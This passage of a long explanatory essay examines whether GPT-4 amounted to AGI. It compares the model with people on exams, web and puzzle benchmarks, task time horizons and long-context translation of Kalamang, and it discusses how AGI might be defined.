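*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and at *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, a single score of exactly zero makes the total zero. Fourati averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% (its score in an earlier version of the figures) to 24%.

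Fourati notes that GPT-4 also scored about 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark and takes the match as support for his method. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. The stricter averages can also give people very low scores. Someone with severe amnesia who scored zero on memory storage would have a geometric mean of zero, however well they reasoned and spoke. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single total can hide a crippling weakness and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside it.

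### What 100% would mean

A typical adult would probably not score 100%. To get full marks for induction, a model must reach the 90th percentile of human test-takers. In science, a model can earn points by getting the top grade in American advanced school exams, which about a fifth of candidates achieve in many subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual rather than anyone with a degree, which is a more demanding standard than the ordinary-person reading.

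They don't give an average adult's score for comparison. If an average adult scored 70%, GPT-4's 27% would look closer to human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, similarly criticizes existing measures in general for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

The scheme does have a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, because psychologists developed the underlying theory to describe people, long before GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this defence covers only the list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests and set the weights and pass marks after GPT-4 came out, and those choices helped determine GPT-4's score.

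A published definition hasn't ended the argument, even for the people who wrote it. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected within hours to the lack of a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then turning to ten requirements from a bet of his, some of which look more like superintelligence, instead of the definition he had helped develop.

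### Whether reaching AGI would matter

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the search for the right definition is misguided. They wrote AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* after some commentators described OpenAI's o3, a model that could search the web and use other software as it reasoned, as a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal because nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and which changed world politics at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to transform the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise around them.

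They also find a flaw in each common kind of definition. OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than the system. For instance, whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which researchers cannot observe directly. Benchmark-based definitions encourage developers to build systems that pass the benchmarks but may be of little other use.

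Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a declaration of AGI shouldn't change anybody's plans, but this is mainly an argument about whether AGI matters. We can say whether the temperature has reached 30°C even though nothing special happens to the weather at that point. Their objection to benchmarks is more relevant to GPT-4, since it applies to the exam scores that impressed people in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this problem by specifying tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, and by advising testers to reword the questions.

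Todd also thinks that life has gone on much as before, but he takes this as a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, because he expects real AGI to have dramatic effects, perhaps including explosive economic growth. He worries that calling current models AGI will make people complacent about what comes later. That may be a good reason to reserve the word for stronger systems, but it isn't evidence of what the public already meant by it.

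*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) calls for researchers to pursue several more specific goals instead of AGI. It argues that talk of AGI makes good goals harder to choose, partly because people who use the word can seem to share an aim when they don't. The definitions it collects differ widely. Marcus's requires roughly human reliability, while another requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every mental skill. GPT-4 met neither, but a later system could easily meet one and not the other.

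### Uneven abilities and a single human level

Phrases such as "human-level AI" suggest that a system advances along a single scale until it reaches our level. A single scale describes people tolerably well, because their scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. But GPT-4 scored 80% for general knowledge and zero for reasoning, and its overall average of 27% is a poor guide to either ability. Researchers often call such a profile "jagged".

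The human performance that AI is compared with isn't fixed either. Someone with a pencil can do much harder sums than someone without one, and a reader of Todd's essay argued that any choice of which tools and how much time to allow people is arbitrary. Machines raise the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a language model that plays chess badly could play better than any human if it downloaded a chess program. Whether that counts as the model's own ability depends on the purpose of the test, since a psychologist would care about the difference and an employer probably wouldn't.

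Uneven abilities make it hard to say when a system is halfway to human level, or roughly there, but the extremes are easier to judge. A system that matched a typical adult at every mental task would be at least human-level, however uneven its strengths, and a chess program that can do nothing else clearly isn't. An uneven system may also be far better than people at many things before it catches up on the last few, so it could have large effects on the world well before everyone agrees that it is AGI.

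### Clear cases of a vague word

Todd accepts that range and skill are matters of degree, so any line between AGI and lesser systems is somewhat arbitrary. He still thinks human level is a natural place to draw it, because an AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a new worker than a tool. He would compare the AI with skilled people, since employers don't pick people at random for most jobs.

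The term "AGI" can also be meaningful even if some systems are hard to classify. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, Deep Blue was clearly not AGI, but a system that could learn and do any mental job as well as an experienced professional clearly would be, at least for anyone who judges by what a system can do.

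"AGI" is also ambiguous as well as vague. Unlike "bald", which has one meaning with no sharp boundary, it has several meanings, and whether GPT-4 counts as AGI depends on which one a person has in mind. GPT-4 was not AGI on the any-task reading, since it couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, and it fell well short on the economic reading. On the generality reading, its breadth makes it close to a clear case of AGI.

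GPT-4 is a doubtful case only on the ordinary-person reading of AGI, which also fits the 2023 polls best. Neither the levels of Morris and colleagues nor the score of Hendrycks and colleagues can decide that case, because neither uses a typical adult as the comparison. Morris and colleagues compare systems with unskilled people at one level and skilled people at the next, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with an unusually capable adult. A typical adult is unskilled at most specialised work but has had decades of practice at reading, talking and remembering what happened yesterday.

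## How GPT-4 compared with people on measured tasks

Giving people and GPT-4 the same tests can help to show whether the model did most mental tasks about as well as a typical adult. Several research groups did this in 2023. GPT-4 outscored most people on some tests and came far behind on others, so the answer depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose and whom they compared it with.

### Exams written for people

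OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the model's results on more than 30 exams and parts of exams. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for any of them. It calculated two scores for each exam, one with all the questions and one without those it had found in the training data, and reported the lower score. The report's percentiles show roughly what share of human candidates did worse than GPT-4.

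| Exam | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semi-final | 99th–100th |
| GRE verbal reasoning, for graduate-school applicants | about 99th |
| SAT reading and writing, for university applicants | about 93rd |
| Uniform Bar Examination, for lawyers | about 90th |
| GRE writing | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC, an advanced school exam | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Language | 14th–44th |
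| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces, a competitive programming site | below 5th |

GPT-4 did well on most of the exams, especially those that reward wide reading. Its low marks in English were surprising for a model known for its fluent prose, and were no better than those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Its mathematics results were erratic. It reached about the 89th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section but came near the bottom on the AMC 10, and it scored twice as many points on the AMC 12, a contest for older students. On LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

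These percentiles compare GPT-4 with people who chose to take an exam and had usually studied for it. A typical adult would do much worse. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) gives scores of 34.5% for non-specialists, not far above chance, and an estimated 89.8% for experts. The expert figure assumes a different expert for each subject, so no single person could come close to GPT-4's score.

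MMLU can therefore show little of how much stronger the models of late 2026 are. GPT-4 was also weak at contest mathematics, but the best models now get gold-medal results at olympiads.

### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

GPT-4's bar exam result became the best known of these, and it shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. The exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical exercises. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing, which is above the most common pass mark of 270.

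Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could not find a source for the 90th percentile in OpenAI's report, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. The figure does roughly match a chart that Illinois published for its February 2019 exam. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to get lower scores. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups and got lower percentiles:

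| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez had to estimate the last two rows, and he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. First-time candidates average 287.6 points, and his figures imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's distance above the average was therefore

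(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3

standard deviations, which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270 and fail. Among those who pass, GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%. Martínez gives this figure as the 48th percentile in his abstract, but in his table the 48th percentile belongs to a score of 300.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of comparison group. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers correct, almost exactly the original result. When he only asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9%, which is the 64th percentile among first-time candidates. When he told it what kind of exam it was taking and showed it sample answers, it got 79.5%, which is the 87th percentile.

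The marks for the written half are less certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's answers had no training as bar examiners and reported using no formal rubric. They compared the answers with good ones from past candidates, whose scores are unknown. At first, they also knew which answers were GPT-4's. Even with a written score 28 points lower, GPT-4 would still reach the most common pass mark. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

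Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. If AGI means matching an ordinary person, neither group is the right comparison, because a typical adult has never studied law and would almost certainly fail. The dispute matters more to the claim that GPT-4 had reached professional standard. It did worse than most people who qualify on the written half, which is closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple choice. A late-2026 model would presumably score higher, but nobody could place it fairly among human candidates without properly graded essays.

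### Four tests of simpler tasks

Four studies from 2023 tested both people and GPT-4 on tasks that need little specialist knowledge. The table shows GPT-4's best overall score in each.

| Test | Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Find facts and combine them | 92% | 15% |
| WebArena | Carry out errands on websites | 78% | 14% |
| ConceptARC | Work out a rule from coloured grids | 91% | 33% |
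| Blocksworld | Plan how to stack blocks | 78% | 36% |

Researchers tend to move on to harder tests as models improve, so the later scores on these four tests come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. The systems of late 2026 would probably score at least as well.

### Looking things up

Mialon and colleagues wrote GAIA because they thought making exams ever harder for people was a poor way to test AI. Its 466 questions are easy to understand but tedious to answer. In one, the solver has to find how many people enrolled in a 2018 trial involving acne patients, according to a US government health website. A much harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The solver has to identify the one who looks smaller, find out which astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group had spent the least time in space.

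Two non-specialist annotators independently answered each question, which neither had written, and got about 92% right. The simplest questions took people around 6 minutes and the most complex around 17. GPT-4 used plugins, add-on tools for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files, and the researchers chose the most suitable ones by hand. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 30% of the easiest questions, 10% of the middle group and none of the hardest, while people managed 94%, 92% and 87%.

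The human score is probably slightly too high. When annotators disagreed about an answer, Mialon and colleagues corrected or dropped the question, which may have removed some questions that people find difficult. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its plugins were new and often changed or disappeared. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 77 percentage points. Mialon and colleagues suggested that AGI depends on a system being as robust as the average person on such questions. GPT-4 fell far short of that standard, which is close to the ordinary-person reading.

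In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had the best score, 64.8%, and GPT-5 scored 62.8%. Those tests used only the about 165 questions with public answers, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Even so, they did worse than the annotators.

### Errands on websites

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, and the software staff use to run an online shop. They wrote 812 tasks, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo, or asking on a forum whether one needs a car in New York. Software showed GPT-4 the text and controls of the current page, carried out the click or keystroke it chose, and repeated this until GPT-4 stopped. A program then checked whether GPT-4 had completed the task.

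Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, and it wrongly called 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. Without that instruction, its success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%, but the share of impossible tasks it identified fell from 78% to 44%, while people identified all of them.

GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Many of the tasks shared a template, with a different product or website filled in. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded every time on only four of the 61 templates they examined. For example, it might copy one software project to a user's account but fail when asked to copy all of a company's projects.

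The human score comes from five computer science graduate students, who attempted 170 of the tasks and took just under two minutes per task on average. They were probably better at the tasks than typical adults. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time.

Better software around the model greatly improved the results. *WebOperator* (2025) lists an agent using GPT-4 that completed 35.5% of the tasks, more than twice the original figure. Another, using the later GPT-4 Turbo, completed 45.7%, and one using GPT-4o completed 53%. So GPT-4 could do more than the first experiment suggested, but only after engineers had worked out how to guide it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) gives 35–45% as the best that agents can do, but that figure was out of date when it was published.

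### Rules behind coloured grids

Many of François Chollet's grid puzzles are difficult for people too, so Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, designed an easier set around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has 30 test grids. Getting most of them right should show that a solver has understood the concept rather than found a trick that works for a single puzzle.

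The 415 people in the final sample were recruited in the United States and Britain through two websites for paid online tasks. People and GPT-4 both had three guesses at each grid. People got 91% right on average, and GPT-4 got 25% at best. A narrow system, written for a 2020 puzzle competition, also beat GPT-4, with 52%.

The comparison was open to two objections. The instructions to GPT-4 were very brief, and it had to read each grid as rows of numbers, while people saw colours. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, tested both. When they gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example, its score rose to 33%. They then took the 48 simplest puzzles, originally included only to check that human participants were paying attention, and gave them as pictures to GPT-4V, the version that accepted images. It solved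 only 25%, compared with 69% for GPT-4 reading numbers and 95% for people.

The human average also depends on the experimenters' choices. They excluded 67 of the 482 participants, mostly for explaining their answers with nonsense such as "Nice". That was reasonable, but including everyone would have lowered the average. Allowing three guesses also raised it, since people got only 73% right on the first.

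That last figure comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of newer models on the same puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% on its first guess when it was given the grids as numbers, slightly more than people. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's, although many of the human explanations were too unclear to classify.

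In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 29% at best when given the puzzles as pictures, which is how people see them. By 2025 the best models matched people's scores on the text version, but they often solved the puzzles differently and still scored far below people on the visual version.

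### Plans for stacking blocks

Blocksworld is a traditional test for planning programs in which the solver rearranges a few coloured blocks into a required stack, moving only blocks with nothing on top of them. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks each. The prompt explained every permitted move. When the problems were written in plain English, GPT-4 solved between 206 and 214 of them, depending on whether it saw an example and how much working the researchers asked for.

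Fifty people each received one of the problems, with the same explanation and an example. Thirty-nine (78%) produced a plan that worked, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. With only 50 answers, the true success rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, but it would still be far above GPT-4's.

The researchers then changed the names but kept the logic the same. For example, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4 solved between 1 and 54 of the 600 renamed problems, and at most 12 when the new names were random strings of letters and numbers. Neither change would have affected a conventional planning program. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching familiar patterns rather than from reasoning about the moves. But they did not test people on the renamed problems, and people might also struggle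 with rules for attacking and feasting on unnamed objects.

GPT-4 did much better on ordinary block problems when a program checked its plans. In a further experiment, the researchers took 50 of these problems that it had failed and had the program point out its mistakes, up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 eventually solved 41. If it had done equally well on all its failures, its total would have been almost 90%, higher than the people's score, though the people had no such help. With the same feedback, it solved only 5 of 50 disguised problems that it had failed.

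Scores from 2023 on this test are a poor guide to current systems, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. The closest comparison is the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which a player has to discover the rules and plan a series of moves. GPT-6 Astra outdid the median human tester on nearly every level, so it may well have overcome the weakness that the disguised blocks exposed, although the games do not test exactly the same thing.

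### How long a task a model can finish

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which works across tasks of very different difficulty. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

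For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR gave 170 tasks to both people and AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they range from small jobs on a computer to software engineering and machine-learning research. METR times the people who succeed and has each model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the model's chance of success is

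*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes. The horizons of leading models then doubled roughly every seven months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR's data as of October 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces. Horizons had therefore grown more than a hundredfold in under three years. METR last updated its page in May 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than that.

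The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours. One reason is that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR (2026) said it needed to build longer ones.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work, so METR calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, this is only about 70 minutes. The curve of success rate against task length that fits both the 50% and 80% figures implies that Claude Opus 4.6 would complete about 95% of five-minute tasks. GPT-4 completed about half of them.

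METR compared GPT-4 with people skilled at the tasks, most of which are technical. An adult with no training in programming would fail many of them, even with unlimited time. GPT-4 could therefore have a five-minute horizon and still be no worse than a typical adult at these tasks. But with that horizon, it could rarely replace a programmer on tasks that take a programmer more than a few minutes, which counts strongly against it on the economic reading of AGI.

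### What GPT-4 lacked

GPT-4 seldom failed for lack of knowledge. It did best on the exams that require the most knowledge, and it failed on grid puzzles that require almost none and on block problems that came with all the necessary rules.

Part of the gap between GPT-4 and people comes from questions that take many steps. On GAIA, the easiest questions take up to about five steps and the middle group roughly five to ten. If every step is equally likely to go wrong, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, so a model that gets 30% of the easiest questions right should get about 9% of the middle group. GPT-4 got 10%. The match is partly luck, because the harder questions also require more tools, but it suggests that small errors added up. People's success rate hardly fell as the questions got longer, presumably because they noticed many of their mistakes.

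GPT-4 was bad at detecting its own mistakes. It labeled most of the feasible website tasks impossible, yet it could repair most of its failed block plans once a program had identified the errors. So its low scores often reflected poor reliability rather than complete inability. This helps explain why the Microsoft researchers, who were looking for what GPT-4 could do at its best, found so many impressive examples.

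GPT-4 had a separate weakness with unfamiliar problems. The disguised blocks problems needed exactly the same moves as the originals, and the only change was that the words no longer resembled anything familiar. Length therefore does not explain GPT-4's failures on them, and neither does carelessness, since feedback hardly helped. GPT-4 also failed nearly a third of even the simplest grid puzzles, which had unfamiliar rules and took only one step to complete. This weakness is serious for anyone who defines AGI by the ability to handle tasks outside a system's training.

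None of these studies used a representative sample of adults. The online workers who solved the grids came closest, but they had volunteered for paid puzzles. Still, the gaps are so wide that a more typical group would probably have beaten GPT-4 on most of the simple tasks and lost badly to it on the exams.

Abram Demski claimed that GPT-4 did at least as well as a random human on most tasks that can be described and completed in text. GAIA and WebArena largely do not test this claim, because they require websites, files or images. The exams mostly support it. But the block problems fit his description, and so do the grids when numbers replace the colours, although people solved the grids as pictures. On both, ordinary people did more than twice as well as GPT-4. Two kinds of puzzle cannot refute a claim about most tasks, but they show that GPT-4 also fell short on tasks that do not require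 expertise.

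## Whether a million-token context window amounts to learning

GPT-4 struggled most with problems unlike those in its training, and its weights stayed fixed once training ended. A model like that can learn something new only from what its user puts in the prompt, and GPT-4's standard context window had room for about 6,000 words. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window held more than a hundred times as much, enough for a textbook, a staff manual or the complete records of a project. If a model can consult all of that every time it answers, perhaps it doesn't matter much that its weights never change. Google's best evidence for this was an experiment in which Gemini translated a language almost absent from its training data, using a grammar book in the prompt.

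### How a model uses its context

GPT-4, Gemini and similar models rely on attention, a calculation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The network turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, the information the token needs), a key (the kind of information it offers) and a value (the information itself). To decide how much token *i* should draw on token *j*, the network multiplies each number in *i*'s query by the matching number in *j*'s key and adds up the results. After some rescaling, this gives a score, *s*ᵢⱼ. The share of attention that *i* gives to *j* is

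*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

where the sum covers every token up to and including *i*. The network then adds up the values, each in proportion to its share.

Suppose page 3 of a long report names the project manager, and the prompt ends with a question about who that is. Most of the attention from the question's tokens can go to the line on page 3, however many pages come in between. If hundreds of other lines look similar, the attention may spread across them and the model may miss the answer.

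Attention also takes a lot of computation. The model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of *n* tokens involves *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs. That is about 34 million pairs for GPT-4's 8,192 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, or nearly 15,000 times as many pairs for a text 122 times as long.

Computation in other parts of the network grows more slowly, and engineers have ways to reduce it, but long prompts still take time. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) reports that the response time of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose by about 720% as the context grew to 15,000 words. Sholto Douglas of DeepMind said that running a 10-million-token window at a decent speed would have been hard without Google's own chips, according to *the one and a half gemini*, a blog post about the Gemini 1.5 release.

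### What Gemini 1.5 Pro could find

Google checked the window with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence in a very long text and asks the model about it. The sentence might give a "magic number" for some city, hidden among the essays of the programmer Paul Graham. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the hidden text 99% of the time in blocks of up to a million tokens.

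Outside testers were limited to that length, but Google's researchers tested the model on up to 10 million tokens of text, 2.8 million of video and 2 million of audio. *Gemini 1.5 and The Biggest Night in AI*, a video commentary on Google's technical report, counts only five misses across all three. In a harder version with 100 hidden items, which the video also describes, the model recalled about 60% to 80% of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's long-context model at the time, did much worse and accepted at most 128,000 tokens.

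Google's demonstrations used more natural material. A 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, sampled at one frame per second, took up over 600,000 tokens. When asked to find the moment a piece of paper comes out of someone's pocket, the model gave the right time and read the details on the paper, a pawn ticket. It also found a scene from a rough line drawing. In another demonstration, Google gave the model more than 800,000 tokens of example code for 3D graphics. It identified what controlled one of the animations and wrote code for a slider to change its speed.

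Google picked these examples, so they don't show how often the model failed. Early users had mixed results. One added two anachronisms to *The Great Gatsby*, and Gemini found both. It also wrongly flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which is in the original novel, because the swastika was a fashionable symbol in the 1920s. For another user, Gemini summarized a long video within a minute but left out important events and got the ending wrong.

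The technical report had better evidence that the model was using the whole window. Google measured how well the model predicted the next token as the preceding text got longer. An earlier Gemini model's predictions got worse once the text grew too long. Gemini 1.5 Pro's kept improving up to a million tokens for documents and 10 million for code, which suggests that it was using material from very far back. Some of the gain with code may have come from repeated passages, which are easy to predict when the first copy is still in the window.

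### A language from a book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it in a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets a grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations, and must translate new sentences. A linguist did the same task from the same kind of materials to give a human score for comparison.

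For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the materials came to about 250,000 tokens, and all of them fitted into the prompt. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, was so pleased with the result that he posted about it a second time, as Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* (2024) reports. These are the scores for translating from English into Kalamang:

| Translator | ChrF score |
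|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 45.8 |
| The linguist | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 |

ChrF measures how closely the spelling of a translation matches a reference translation. Let *P* be the share of short letter sequences in the new translation that also occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's sequences that the new translation reproduces. The score is

ChrF = 100 × (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

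where β is usually 2, which gives *R* more weight. An identical translation scores 100, but a bad one rarely scores 0, because unrelated sentences share some letters.

The grammar has been public since 2022, so the model might have come across it in training. But Dean reported that the model's translations were almost random without the materials in the prompt, so it must have got nearly all its Kalamang from them. The experiment is therefore unusually good evidence of learning by Chollet's standard, which is based on how a system got its skill and how much practice it needed. The model had already been trained on vast amounts of text in other languages, but the linguist also knew a good deal about how languages work.

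*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.0. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a context window of the same size, scored only slightly lower.

The results are too uncertain to show that Gemini beat the linguist. The test has only 50 sentences in each direction, and Shaw and colleagues found that scores like these have a standard deviation of about three points, more than twice the gap between Gemini and the linguist. The human score also comes from a single person. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that this person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them, and that the same person later rated both their own translations and the model's.

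One sceptic quoted by Slator asked whether any of the 200 speakers had checked the translations. ChrF scores translations against existing reference translations, so it doesn't require speakers to check them, but it doesn't measure whether a sentence sounds natural.

Shaw and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a grammar and dictionary of Kanuri, a language with millions of speakers in and around Nigeria. Native speakers then compared its translations with those of other native speakers. On a scale where 100% means that the judges showed no preference, GPT-4.1 scored at most 15% for naturalness and 35% for meaning. Its ChrF scores were also far lower for Kanuri than for Kalamang, partly because the sentences were longer and more complicated.

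A linguist who worked from the same Kanuri books did little better than the model, scoring 19.3 on ChrF. The model scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary and example sentences. Google's comparison of Gemini to "a person learning from the same content" therefore seems fair, but the person in that comparison was a long way from speaking the language.

### Explanations or examples

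A grammar book explains how a language works and illustrates the explanations with example sentences. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the model had learned Kalamang from a grammar manual, which suggests that it read the rules and applied them. Aycock and colleagues tested this by separating the book's explanations from its examples and word pairs. The examples and word pairs made up less than a fifth of the book's roughly 500 pages by word count. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Pro, either one of the two parts or the whole book, and scored it with ChrF++, a version of ChrF that also accounts for word order.

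| What the prompt contained | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. It seemed to add 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but most of this gap disappeared when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word breakdown. Aycock and colleagues also found that the scores depended closely on how many of the words in the test appeared in the prompt. The explanations mention Kalamang words, which may explain why they doubled the score into Kalamang on their own.

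The researchers then trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini did with the whole book.

They used Flash because Pro was too expensive, so their results don't prove that Pro ignored the explanations. But two later experiments with other models also found that grammar explanations added little. In Shaw and colleagues' tests on Kalamang, GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the example sentences and 58.2 with both. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use such materials by rewarding it for good translations from other languages. Its ChrF score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. When they repeated the training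 and the test with one of the materials left out, the score was 26.3 without the dictionary, 27.3 without the example sentences and 33.2 without the grammar passages.

The evidence therefore suggests that these models learned Kalamang more from example sentences than from explanations of its grammar. This is still learning. Children pick up their first language from examples long before anyone explains its grammar to them, and the linguist with the Kanuri grammar couldn't turn its rules into fluent sentences either. But the finding does weaken the broader claim that a model can acquire a skill by reading about it, since in many jobs a new employee has to follow written rules with few worked examples. Aycock and colleagues did find that Gemini could make some use of explanations. It got better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones when they gave it a plain list of Kalamang's grammatical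 features along with the examples.

### Finding a fact and using the whole text

The needle test has a similar weakness to the grammar experiment, because a model can do well without taking in most of the text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test based on whole novels, objects that the hidden sentence stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) designed 13 more demanding tasks for *RULER*. In one, statements such as X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and X3 equals X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable equal to 12345. In another, it has to find the most common words in a long list. They tested 17 models that supposedly handled at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still did well at that length.

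Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the models tested. Its average score fell only from 96.7% at 4,000 tokens to 94.4% at 128,000, while a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window fell from 96.6% to 81.2%. Gemini could therefore use long texts, at least on artificial tasks. But the longest text in the test was 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of Gemini's window.

Other tests remove the clues that make a fact easy to find. In NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", the question is worded differently from the hidden sentence. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text includes the fact that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model is asked which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

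*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 36.7% on this test at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Larger models would probably do better on both.

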